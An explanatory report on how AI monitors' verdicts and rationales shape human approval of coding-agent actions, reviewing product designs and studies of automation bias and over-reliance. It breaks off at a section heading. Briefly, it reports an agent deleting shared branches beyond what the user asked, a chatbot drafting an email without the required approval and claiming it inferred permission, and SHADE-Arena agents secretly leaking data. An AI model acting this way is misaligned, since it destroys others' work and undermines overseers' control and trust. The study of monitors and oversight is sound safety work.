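# How an AI monitor's stated reasons affect human approval of agent actions

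## Monitors, approvers and what an approval prompt shows

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person, the approver, to allow or deny a consequential action before they take it. The approval prompt is the screen or message that presents this request. During 2026, the makers of several leading coding agents added a monitor, which is a separate automated system, usually a second language model, that judges the agent's proposed actions.

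A monitor can give the approver a bare verdict, such as "allow", "deny" or "risky". It can also give a rationale, meaning reasons in words. Evidence, such as the exact command, a log entry or a quoted line from a file, differs from both because the approver can check it directly. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard needs to know whether rationales help people catch harmful actions or mostly lead them to agree with the monitor even when it is wrong. Coding agents are a good place to start because their makers document the approval process in some detail.

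### One request, from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work within a code project. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, which also holds their colleagues' work. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

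Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would have approved. In this case, nobody attacked the agent and it had no hidden aim.

Fixed rules sort the agent's steps before any person or monitor sees them. Listing branches changes nothing, so the rules allow it, but they don't automatically allow the deletion. Without a monitor, the agent stops and the approver gets a prompt. If the user has switched on Anthropic's monitor, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If this first pass flags the action, the monitor reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It would block the branch deletion because the request was vague,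 the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

That last ground is about the user's intention, which the user knows better than any monitor can. In Anthropic's own tests, the monitor let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses the company examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. The approver, however, may not know which branches the pattern matches or whether anyone can restore them. The best argument for letting the monitor and the approver exchange information is that each has some the other lacks.

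### Who decides in current products

In the oldest arrangement, a person alone decides whether to approve an agent's action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, still works this way by default. For example, deleting branches on a server requires network access, which Codex keeps off unless the user enables it. The agent would therefore have to request approval, and under the standard settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, that request goes to the user.

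Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, has a similar default for its Copilot agent. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Manual permissions let common read-only commands run and hold riskier ones, such as the file-deleting command `rm`, for confirmation. The approver sees the tool's name and inputs, including the raw text of a terminal command. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* describes the basic choice as "Allow Once" or "Skip", though the approver can also approve a group of commands that begin the same way. The agent's explanation of its actions appears in the same conversation, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns users to review the actual inputs and "not only the agent's explanation".

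Claude Code also has a Manual mode, but new sessions no longer start in it. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly on the grounds that users approve 97% of prompts and that paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

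In auto mode the monitor decides, and the user mostly sees notices about blocked actions. One example from Anthropic is "bash denied by auto mode · [Data Exfiltration]", with the rule that the monitor matched in square brackets. The user has to open a list of recent denials to read the command itself. A user who did want the server branches deleted can mark the denied action for a retry or give permission in the next message, but Anthropic requires that message to name both the action and its specific target. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

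Codex offers the same division of labour as an option. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that takes over approval requests and gives a rationale for each decision. This reviewer reads the working agent's visible messages, while Anthropic withholds them from its monitor so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. When the reviewer denies a request, the working agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The user can pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

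A person in this arrangement makes very few decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex may act freely. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

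In VS Code's Assisted permissions, by contrast, the monitor is a language model that assesses every tool call, and the user must confirm only the calls it does not approve as safe. If it did not approve the branch deletion, the user would get a prompt. Microsoft does not say whether the prompt includes the model's reasons. Even without them, the prompt conveys a verdict, because a user who understands the setting can infer that the monitor did not judge the call safe.

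An experimental feature in the May 2026 releases of VS Code came closer to giving a full rationale. Terminal confirmations could include an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation (GitHub, 2026), so the approver saw the command, a verdict and a reason together before deciding. Microsoft's approvals guide did not list the feature in November 2026, so most users may not see it.

| Product and setting | Default? | Who decides | What reaches the person |
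|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approval | Yes | Person | The agent's request for approval |
| VS Code, Manual permissions | Yes | Person | Tool name and raw inputs; in an experimental feature, also a risk level and short explanation |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | No | Person | A permission prompt for the action |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Yes | Monitor | After a block, the name of the rule; the command is in a separate list |
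| Codex, Auto-review | No | Monitor | The review's status; in the app, sometimes a risk level and an assessment of user authorisation |
| VS Code, Assisted permissions | No | Monitor clears, person decides the rest | A confirmation prompt for each call the monitor did not approve |

So monitors in these products give their reasons mainly to the agent, to help it find another route. The person approving tends to see either the raw action with no second opinion or a second opinion of a word or two. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found much the same split among five commercial agents they examined in May and June 2026. Users faced either frequent prompts or automatic reviewers that they could barely see into. An approver also cannot question a monitor's reasoning about an action if no prompt appears. In one trial, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without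 asking, even though Michael and Roesner had set it to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request.

### Two hypotheses about reasons

Suppose the branch deletion does reach an approver, with a note from the monitor: "Deny. The pattern matches eleven branches on the shared server, and four contain unmerged work."

One hypothesis is that the note helps because it supplies facts. The approver may not have known what the pattern matched. Unlike a bare "deny", the note gives them something specific to look up and helps them catch the monitor's mistakes. If the four branches are the approver's own abandoned experiments, the objection no longer applies and they can reasonably allow the deletion.

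The opposing hypothesis is that approvers accept the note's conclusion instead of checking for themselves. An approver would read the note, find it sensible and follow its recommendation without opening the list of branches. If the monitor wrote "Allow. All eleven branches are merged and belong to you" and this was false, the note would be persuasive because of the same kind of detail that makes a true note useful.

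When the monitor is right, both hypotheses predict the same decision from the approver, so only its errors can distinguish them. Which errors the approver sees depends on the arrangement. Under Assisted permissions, an action that the monitor wrongly clears never produces a prompt, so the worst effect of a bad rationale is that the approver rejects a harmless action. A risk label on an ordinary confirmation prompt can do more harm, because the approver may see a mistaken "low risk" label on an action whose problem they might have caught unaided.

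Earlier research gives some support to each side. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, cite work in which explanations improved joint decisions by people and AI, and other work in which people misread explanations or relied more on the system. Their own interviews with 17 experienced developers give more support to the pessimistic view. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, a shortcut that saves effort much as a monitor's note would. But the sample is small, 12 of the 17 worked at one company, and the study covered oversight of agents in general, not monitors' rationales.

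The two hypotheses may also describe different people, or the same person at different times. Trębacz and colleagues observe that users approve commands they do not fully understand, and attribute this to lack of expertise, fatigue or both. A user who has never deleted a branch from a server could learn from a rationale, while one who knows what the command does but is tired after fifty prompts may take the rationale as a reason not to read the command.

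### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996 in work on decision aids, drawing on highly automated cockpits. In a flight-simulator study they published with colleagues in 1998, professional pilots received a false engine-fire warning while their other instruments showed a healthy engine, and pilots shut the engine down anyway. A year earlier, in *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had introduced terms for the wider problem, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it when it would have helped. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count automation bias among the obstacles to overseeing AI agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies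 to the Act's listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, names automation bias as a tendency that human overseers must be able to remain aware of. The cockpit result applies only partly to approval prompts. The pilots could see the contrary evidence on their instruments, much as an approver can see the raw command, but the warning came with no reasons for them to evaluate.

Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the subjects could see that the number came from a wheel. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who oversee agents are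 similarly more ready to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. An approval prompt with "low risk" printed above the command creates that situation. Unlike the wheel's number, a monitor's verdict is relevant to the decision, so an approver who shifts towards a usually accurate verdict may be acting sensibly. Anchoring is harmful when the verdict is wrong and the approver, having read it first, checks the command less carefully.

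## How to tell better judgement from mere agreement

Suppose a company adds its AI monitor's reasons to approval prompts, and its approvers start making the right decision more often. They may be catching more harmful actions themselves, or just agreeing more often with a monitor that is usually right. Overall accuracy would rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

### Why accuracy and agreement mislead

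Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how accuracy depends on agreement. If an AI adviser is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad and follows it half the time, at random, will be right 50% of the time. If something persuades them to follow it 90% of the time, still at random, their accuracy rises to 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), although their judgement has not improved. They could reach 70% by always following the advice, but then the decision would not need a person.

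Opposite behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this adviser. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and all the advice they reject is correct, as if an approver overruled the monitor only when it was right.

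Measures of agreement are even less informative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. Both rise by the same amount whether the advice people follow is good or bad.

### The comparisons a study needs

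To find out whether a rationale improved judgement, researchers have to split the results by whether the monitor was right and compare them with those of a group that judged the same actions without the monitor. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define over-reliance as people making more mistakes with an AI's help than unaided people make, on items the AI got wrong. If approvers allow 80% of the harmful actions that a monitor wrongly cleared, the rationale may have misled them, or the actions may look so innocent that unaided approvers would have allowed just as many.

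People and a monitor can miss many of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, people working without the monitor blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that it would also have blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it would have let through. So a researcher can't assume that the unaided group's overall catch rate applies to the commands the monitor misses.

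The unaided group should also have about as much practice as the aided one. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between the first and last rounds. Anyone who compared aided raters in late rounds with unaided raters in early rounds would have credited the AI with the benefits of practice.

A weakness of splitting by the monitor's verdict, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge for their own study, is that a wrong verdict can come with correct and useful information. Suppose the monitor's note on the branch deletion is "Allow. The pattern matches eleven branches on the shared server." If the user wanted to delete only local branches, the verdict is wrong, but the mention of the shared server might lead the approver to deny the request.

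The last comparison is with the monitor alone. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, most people matched faces more accurately with an algorithm's help, but the average person's interventions tended to make the results worse than the algorithm's own. A study that compared them only with unaided people would have counted this as a success. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if there is complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

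Even complementarity doesn't prove that people catch the AI's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that assisted people narrowly beat the AI on questions where it was unsure, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right revealed this.

### Unsafe approvals, wrongful denials and signal detection

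Accuracy also combines two errors that can have very different consequences. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe actions that the approver allows, and the wrongful denial rate is the share of safe actions that the approver denies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the unsafe approval rate as the main measure in an experiment on approval prompts, but also reports how often people approve legitimate actions. Without that second measure, a prompt that made people reject everything would get a perfect score.

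Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a way to read the two rates together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. For approval prompts, a hit is the denial of an unsafe action, and a false alarm is the denial of a safe one. The hit rate H is therefore one minus the unsafe approval rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the wrongful denial rate. The theory turns them into a sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c:

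d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each action gives the approver some impression of danger. Unsafe actions seem more dangerous on average, but some safe actions seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones. The approver denies any action that seems more dangerous than some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that safe and unsafe actions give. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages, so an approver with a positive c is reluctant to deny actions and one with a negative c is quick to deny them.

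Suppose approvers deny 50% of unsafe actions and 10% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. The company then puts a banner on every prompt warning that agents have destroyed users' data. The banner contains no information about the particular action, so it makes safe and unsafe actions seem more alarming by the same amount, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for denial. If c falls to zero, approvers will deny 74% of unsafe actions and 26% of safe ones. They now approve 26% of unsafe actions instead of 50%, but d′ is still 1.28, so they are no better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones.

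A rationale improves judgement only if it makes unsafe actions look more different from safe ones, which raises d′. An alarming rationale might also raise d′ by leading some people to read commands more carefully. The formulas assume that impressions of safe and unsafe actions vary equally. If they don't, a change of threshold alone can alter the calculated d′.

Real changes to a prompt can affect both d′ and c. Between the most basic prompt and the fullest design that Hossain and colleagues tested, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, while wrongful denials rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Their pooled counts imply that d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77, meaning people got better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and that c fell from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning they also became more willing to deny actions.

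In two other studies, only the threshold seems to have moved. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave people word puzzles and found that AI recommendations, with or without explanations, made them readier to report a theme but did not significantly change their sensitivity (d′). Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, saw a similar pattern with language models as the overseers. Longer accounts of how an answer had been checked led some models to reject more correct answers, but they already caught nearly every error, so detection had little room to improve.

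In small experiments, a participant can also have a hit rate of 100%, which makes z(H) infinite. Each participant in Hossain and colleagues' study judged only six unsafe actions, so this would happen for anyone who denied all six. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. Six out of six then becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

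### Measures that use the approver's first answer

Researchers can learn more about each decision if people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues use this sequence to define two measures of appropriate reliance:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the correct advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

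Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always takes the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. If a rationale merely makes people more likely to agree, AI reliance should rise and self-reliance should fall. If it helps them tell good advice from bad, at least one score should rise without the other falling.

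The sequence comes from research on the "judge-advisor system", in which a judge makes an estimate, hears from an adviser and then gives a final estimate. Studies of this kind often report the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an approver first rates an action's risk at 30 out of 100, sees the monitor's rating of 80 and settles on 60. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, meaning the approver moved 60% of the way towards the monitor's rating. The result would be 0.6 whether the true risk was 90 or 10, so this measure also needs to be calculated separately for cases where the monitor was right and cases where it was wrong.

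Schemmer and colleagues' measures deal with that problem, but they leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agree. For approval prompts, the excluded cases include a worrying one, where the approver is inclined to allow a harmful action and the monitor also clears it. If a detail in the monitor's rationale then alerts the approver to the danger, neither measure counts the correction.

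These measures also require a first answer, which ordinary approval prompts don't collect. Asking for one may change the result because people can anchor on their own initial guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. Researchers have not settled on a standard, and according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), there is still little work on whether such measures are valid across different fields.

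### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose every action reaches an approver along with the monitor's verdict and rationale. On unsafe actions, the monitor is right, meaning that its verdict is "deny", with probability q. Unaided approvers deny 50% of unsafe actions, regardless of what the monitor would have concluded. With the rationale, they deny 95% of unsafe actions when the verdict is "deny" and 20% when it is "allow". The approver and monitor together therefore catch this share of unsafe actions:

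0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.75q + 0.20

If the monitor alone catches a share q, a person and the monitor together catch more than the unaided 50% whenever q is above 0.4, so even a rather poor monitor would seem to help. But they catch more than the monitor alone only when q is below 0.8. Anthropic's monitor caught 83% of the real overeager actions in its tests, which would put it just above that limit.

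At q = 0.9, the pair catches 87.5% of unsafe actions, which is far better than 50% and slightly worse than the monitor's 90%. But among the actions that the monitor misses, which only the approvers can catch, the approvers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%.

Safe actions need the same calculation. Let r be the probability that the monitor correctly allows a safe action. Suppose unaided approvers wrongly deny 10% of safe actions, again regardless of the monitor's verdict. With the rationale, they deny 2% when the verdict is "allow" and 65% when it is "deny". The pair's wrongful denial rate is:

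0.02r + 0.65(1 − r) = 0.65 − 0.63r

The pair makes fewer wrongful denials than unaided approvers when r is above about 0.87, and fewer than the monitor alone when r is below about 0.95. At r = 0.98, the wrongful denial rates are 10% for unaided approvers, 3.3% for the pair and 2% for the monitor. At these values of q and r, the pair makes fewer errors of both kinds than unaided approvers but more than the monitor alone.

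Most actions that agents propose are safe, which changes what these percentages mean in practice. Suppose 1% of 20,000 prompts are for unsafe actions:

| | Unaided approvers | Monitor alone | Approvers with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions caught, of 200 | 100 | 180 | 175 |
| Caught among the monitor's 20 misses | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Safe actions wrongly denied, of 19,800 | 1,980 | 396 | About 645 |
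| Overall accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% |

The approvers catch four unsafe actions that the monitor missed but approve nine that it correctly denied, so they stop five fewer unsafe actions than the monitor alone would. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here, because someone who approved all 20,000 actions would be 99% accurate. Although the monitor wrongly denies only 2% of safe actions, 396 of its 576 denials are mistakes.

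Sensitivity can mislead in this example too. Across all prompts, d′ rises from 1.28 without the rationale to about 3.0 with it. But once the verdict is held fixed, the approvers are no better than before at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. Their d′ is 1.26 where the verdict is "deny" and 1.21 where it is "allow". The overall gain comes from the monitor's information, which a bare verdict might have conveyed just as well. The approvers shifted their threshold with the verdict, to a c of about −1.0 after "deny" and 1.4 after "allow".

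It is sensible for reviewers to shift somewhat toward the monitor's recommendation. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with an imperfect but useful warning system does best with a separate decision threshold for each of the system's outputs. Here, that means being more lenient after "allow".

The rarity of unsafe actions also justifies leniency. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for choosing the best threshold, c, based on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. With 99 safe actions for every unsafe one, a c of zero is best only if approving an unsafe action is 99 times as harmful as denying a safe one. If it is ten times as harmful, an unaided approver with a d′ of 1.28 should set c at about 1.8 and would catch only 13% of unsafe actions. A low catch rate may therefore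 mean that approvers have too little information to justify denying more actions, not that they are lazy.

For the same reason, unsafe approval rates from the laboratory may not match those at work. Half of the actions that Hossain and colleagues showed each participant were malicious, so denying a doubtful action was much more likely to be right than it would be in ordinary use. But a study that relies on natural errors needs very many prompts, since the example's 20,000 contain only 20 unsafe actions that the monitor misses. Anthropic's trial replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which kept such commands rare but still gave the company 1,053 of them to score.

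## What a rationale adds to a bare verdict

In the worked example, approvers did better with the monitor's rationale than without it, but a bare verdict might have produced the same gain. To test this, an experiment needs a group that sees the verdict without the reasons. Two large studies included such a group, one on fact-checking and one on screening proposals for an innovation challenge. In both, the reasons seem to have made people follow the AI more, at least in some cases, but did not clearly improve their decisions.

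### An AI fact-checker with parts of its answer removed

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers whether 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the correct answer. The workers' assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

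The assistant was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, well ahead of the workers. But the main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and unaided people did better. Approvers would face a similar selection if a monitor cleared the actions it was sure about and sent them the rest.

Ten separate groups of about 72 people each took part. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The table splits their accuracy by whether the assistant's verdict was right, even for groups that never saw the verdict. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

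| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence and rationale, with or without confidence | Higher | No significant change |
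| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Two opposing outputs | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is an inference from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. It means that people who saw both the rationale and the verdict correctly judged fewer than half of the sentences the assistant got wrong, while unaided people correctly judged more than 60% of the same sentences. The first group did worse even though a tutorial told them to be critical and every display warned that the information could be misleading.

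The verdict alone helped when it was right, and the harm it did when it was wrong was not statistically significant. In the researchers' model, the estimated harm was more than twice as large when people also saw the evidence and rationale. This is the best available sign that reasons add both benefit and harm to a verdict. But Jain and colleagues compared each display with the unaided group and did not report a direct test between the two displays. They also did not show that a bare verdict is harmless. At least one of the "no significant change" results narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, while the harm from a verdict with a confidence score narrowly met it.

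Confidence scores did little to protect people from the assistant's mistakes. The assistant was unsure about all 280 sentences, so its scores gave people a reason to be cautious. Yet when the assistant was wrong, people who saw the score with the verdict and rationale still did significantly worse than unaided people.

Only the search results with quoted evidence improved accuracy when the assistant was right without hurting it when the assistant was wrong. They raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other display produced a significant overall gain. One chart caption gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the separate figures for when the assistant was right and wrong fit 67.3%. The assistant's searching was apparently useful even when its conclusion was wrong.

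Whether evidence alone is the best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table held for other sentences, the full explanation would give higher overall accuracy than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, which a good monitor would easily exceed. But the gain would come from agreeing with correct verdicts, so evidence alone would still be better for an approver whose job is to catch the monitor's mistakes.

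In the two-sided condition, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This removed the over-reliance, but people also stopped benefiting when the assistant was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group. It wasn't a very strong test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and many people may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in the next longest display.

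### Practice and the combined score

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences had risen to 74.1%. The full explanation with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Neither the explanation without the score nor the evidence alone made a significant difference.

The researchers conclude that help which suits beginners can be useless or harmful to more skilled people. That is plausible, and it matters for approvers, who may see hundreds of prompts. But the original benefit from evidence may also have been partly luck. It was the only significant gain among nine comparisons with the unaided group, and its p-value of 0.023 is not strong evidence across that many comparisons.

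The same doubt applies to the study's best-known number. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote elsewhere. With unaided people, this combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. With people who saw the evidence, it reached 91.3%, a clear case of complementarity. But the evidence group was open to workers from the earlier rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have helped. When they later compared equally practised workers, the combination scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a cut-off look better than it is. Most of the dependable gain came from deciding which cases people should judge rather than from showing them evidence.

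These results apply only partly to approval prompts. People can use a web page to check whether a sentence is true, but an approver can't use a quotation to establish what the user really wanted. The crowd workers also had no stake in the answers, while a developer may lose work by approving the wrong command. Finally, the assistant was built on a model that is now old. A current monitor would make fewer mistakes, though its mistaken rationales might be harder to detect.

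### Earlier findings

Researchers had noticed the trade-off between help and harm before they studied AI monitors. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) compared language models' explanations with retrieved passages in a fact-checking task, and found that people relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this problem but, as in the DeepMind debate, made them less willing to follow good advice.

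Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. That pattern helps explain why the DeepMind team looked for sentences on which people still did better than the AI.

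### Screening proposals with a verdict or a narrative

The other direct comparison comes from a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs funding challenges for social entrepreneurs. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators on whether 48 proposals should go forward. The evaluators had no AI help, a pass-or-fail verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the verdict and a narrative justifying it.

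The conclusions have become less favourable to narratives with each version of the paper. The 2024 draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, distinguished objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. Narratives made no difference when the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, but when the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with a narrative than with a bare verdict. The effect was similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. Mouse tracking also showed that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal overruled the AI more often, especially when they had a narrative. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of scrutiny.

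By 2025 the emphasis had moved to decision quality. Evaluators screened proposals better with either kind of AI help than with none. They complied more with narratives than with bare verdicts, but their screening was no better. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that narratives led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

The newest version of the study is even more critical of narrative explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes it as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Narratives substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The 2024 draft associated narratives with more scrutiny,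 at least among the evaluators who engaged most, but the new version describes persuasive text replacing checking.

All three versions appear to rest on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as three findings. The size of the extra compliance is also uncertain. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI in 54% of decisions made without its help and in roughly 75% of decisions in both AI conditions. If so, most of the shift came from the verdict, and the narrative changed which advice people followed more than how often they followed it. That would fit the report that narratives had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection.

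The clearest harm in the MIT Solve experiment was an increase in wrongful rejections, which correspond to wrongful denials at an approval prompt. The experiment is weaker evidence that a narrative would lead people to approve something dangerous. Rejection was also the cautious choice for an evaluator, much as denial is for an approver, and a written reason may have made it easier to justify. Unlike approving commands, screening proposals has no agreed right answer. Evaluators were counted as wrong when they disagreed with a few experts, whereas whether a command deletes a colleague's work is a matter of fact.

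Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) similarly found that narrative explanations from language models increased reliance on the AI, even when it was wrong, without improving accuracy. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with various kinds of help, including a plain AI prediction and a written explanation. The study also suggested that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

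### Two candidate answers instead of one

A monitor could also show its second most likely answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions included graduate-level science, reading comprehension and detecting deception. The main analysis covers 122 questions on which the model was uncertain.

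On the 46 questions the model got right, the two candidates raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition that Jain and colleagues use, because accuracy on the model's mistakes did not fall. The candidates failed to help people catch errors, which is a lesser fault than causing new ones. Since no group saw the two answers without explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations had any effect.

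The deception questions come closest to an approver's job, because participants had to say whether an AI's behaviour was suspicious. Some used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one, such as leaking private data. Others showed a chatbot promoting a false answer or steering a user towards an unsafe action.

Only 17 of the 122 questions were of this kind. On these, unaided people gave 26 correct answers out of 51, and people with the two candidates gave 35. The model alone was right on 14 of the 17, so people with its help still did worse than the model. In the deception cases where a correct suggestion changed the majority's answer, the AI in the transcript was misbehaving. People had been inclined to see nothing wrong, and the suggestion apparently led them to look again. A monitor's warning should work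 this way, but the sample is far too small to show that it usually does.

The same study gives a reason to be wary of confidence scores on approval prompts. On the deception tasks, none of the 39 measures of the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. A monitor with the same weakness would show about as much confidence in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

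### An explanation in place of the source

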